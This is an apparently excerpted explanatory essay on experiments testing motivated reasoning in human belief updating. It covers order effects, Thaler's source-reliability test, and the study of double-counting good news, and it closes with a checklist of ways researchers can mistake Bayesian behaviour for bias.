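Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told some people a politically relevant fact and asked for their opinion. They asked others what their opinion would be if the same fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari, people responded less to the real fact than to the hypothetical one, especially when it was unfavourable. The weaker response may be motivated, but the design doesn't rule out honest distrust of the source, because people can reasonably doubt something they are told is true but have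 to accept something they are told to suppose.

Little and Nunnari use the order of information instead. A Bayesian should reach the same belief from the same evidence, whatever order it arrives in. In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot proposals. For each one, they saw a reason for or against it and learned which party's politicians supported it. If partisanship distorted how they read the reason, the endorsement should have had more effect when it came first, but it did not. As in earlier research, participants found reasons that agreed with their existing views more persuasive, but a Bayesian could do that too.

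In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal. When they found out their side only after seeing the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

An order effect alone does not prove a motive, since the BIASR trainee's beliefs also depend on order. But learning which side one has to argue is not evidence about the proposal, so it gives her faulty memory no evidence to distort. A more serious alternative is that people who knew their side paid attention to whatever they could use in the argument, which would bias their beliefs even if they had no wish to believe either side.

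### A test with nothing to learn

Thaler, whose updating rule treats a wish as extra evidence, designed a three-step experiment in which a Bayesian should not update.

1. The participant answers a question with a number that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. This is her median.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. One is always right and the other is always wrong. The source tells her that the true answer is higher than her number, or that it is lower.
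3. She says how likely it is that the message came from the source that is always right, and earns more if she is accurate.

Suppose the trainee thinks she outscored 60 of 100 other people, and the message is that the answer is higher. The reliable source would send this message if she had outscored more than 60, which by her own account has a probability of one half. The unreliable source would send it if she had outscored fewer than 60, which also has a probability of one half. So

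P(reliable | "higher") = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

and the same is true if the message is "lower". If a wish doubles her odds in favour of good news and halves them for bad, she will trust "higher" at 67% and "lower" at 33%.

This rules out several look-alikes. The trainee can't give the evidence too little weight, because there isn't any. She can't distrust a message for being surprising, because she has just said that both messages are equally likely. Her guess already reflects her confidence in her ability.

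In the first experiment, the 987 Americans who passed the attention checks answered nine political questions, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, along with some neutral ones and one about their own performance. On the political questions, they considered messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. This gap was larger for stronger partisans. Trust in neutral messages fell in between. The effect appeared on eight of the nine topics, and a replication a year later confirmed it.

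On political questions, but not on neutral ones, participants also trusted a source that was always wrong 6 points more than one that was always right. If someone's guess is too high, the reliable source will say "lower" and the unreliable one "higher". People whose wishes had pushed their guesses too high wanted the answer to be higher still, so they preferred the false message.

On the question about performance, Thaler (2021) found in *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* that men trusted good news about themselves about 12 points more than bad news, while for women the gap was close to zero. Men also overestimated the number of people they had outscored, by 5.8 on average, while women were about right. Men and women were equally biased on politics, so the women were not better Bayesians in general. Their near-zero average on performance could also combine some women who trusted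 good news more with others who trusted bad news more.

In later experiments with more than 1,500 people, Thaler asked about topics such as child leukaemia survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. The answers are pleasant or unpleasant to learn, but they are not about the person learning them.

| Welcome message about | Extra trust, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The state of the world | −0.2 |
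| One's political party's positions | 5.3 |
| One's own performance | 8.5 |

The first figure is precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the others. In a separate survey, most people expected good news of this kind to make others happier but not to bias them. The simpler explanation is that people distort only beliefs about themselves or their own side, though news about strangers may just give too little pleasure to distort anything.

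The test depends heavily on the first step. Suppose a modest trainee says 60 but privately thinks there is a 55% chance that she did better. By Bayes' rule, she should then think "higher" is 55% likely to be true and "lower" 45% likely. She would show a gap of 10 points, as large as the ones Thaler found, without any motive.

Thaler therefore also asked for a range around each guess. Participants whose guess was exactly in the middle of their range showed much the same bias, so they had probably not confused the median with the mean. This check would not detect a modest person who lowered the guess and both ends of the range. But modesty could explain the political results only if partisans had understated how far they agreed with their own party, and their guesses already leaned towards it. Modesty is a more natural explanation for the question about performance, but the men, who showed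 the bias, had overrated themselves.

Some participants could also bid for a message. They were willing to pay for one but bid no differently on political topics than on neutral ones, so they don't seem to have expected to misuse it. This is a problem for Salonia's test, which detects a bias only in people who foresee it.

### Judging where good news came from

*Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) studied whether people count the same good news twice. Participants took an IQ test and then received reports from two computer players, Ann and Bob, on whether they had scored in the top half. Ann's report was right two-thirds of the time. Bob was equally likely to repeat Ann's report or to pass on a second, independent one. When the reports matched, participants had to judge whether Bob was only repeating Ann.

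Here a Bayesian can learn something about whether the reports are independent, and her answer depends on whether they are good or bad. If she is 60% sure that she is in the top half, she should think it 37% likely that two good reports are independent, but 34% likely that two bad ones are. An experimenter who compared only the raw answers would mistake this difference for vanity.

Bolte and Fan found a gap of about 4 points that Bayesian updating could not explain. They found no such gap among other participants, who judged reports about a ball drawn at random. The experimenters chose the mix of balls to match each person's confidence in her own score.

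Participants' beliefs about their own scores did not show a significant bias, possibly because even a measurable bias about a source can leave those beliefs nearly correct. Someone who starts out 60% confident should become 86% confident after two good reports if they are independent, and 75% confident if one repeats the other. If she thinks independence is 4 percentage points more likely, her confidence rises by less than half a point.

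In an experiment by Avtar and Ballyk (2026), which Qiao describes, participants received a message about themselves from one of two sources and estimated how likely it was that the message came from the more informative one. Their answers leaned in the flattering direction, especially when knowing the source made more difference to what they should conclude about themselves. As with the trainee who doubted her test, a confident Bayesian will also attribute good news to the more informative source, so experimenters have to compare each answer with the one that person's prior implies.

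### A checklist of mistakes

Most of these mistakes leave a trace that a modeller can look for before adding a motive.

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Counting every refusal to look as avoidance | People refuse almost as often when the answer can't threaten their self-image |
| Taking "most people think they are above average" as proof of bias | Most people say they are probably above the median, but their stated probabilities average one half |
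| Assuming that people's priors are correct | Average confidence falls after a test even though people weight good and bad results correctly |
| Mistaking underreaction for vanity | Average confidence rises among people who started above 50% and falls among those who started below |
| Mistaking surprise for displeasure | Pessimists distrust good news as much as optimists distrust bad news |
| Leaving out a neutral task | The same gap between good and bad news appears when people judge something that has nothing to do with them |
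| Relying on misreported medians | The truth is on the welcome side of people's guesses more than half the time |
| Applying the bias to every pleasant belief | The model predicts a bias about cancer survival rates, and people show none |
| Inferring what people want to believe from which tests they choose | A curve that rises with confidence and one that falls fit the choices equally well |
| Asking only about the score | People accept a bad result but say that the test was unimportant or that they hadn't tried |
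| Treating a forgotten result as a disbelieved one | People can't recall the result but recognise it when they see it |
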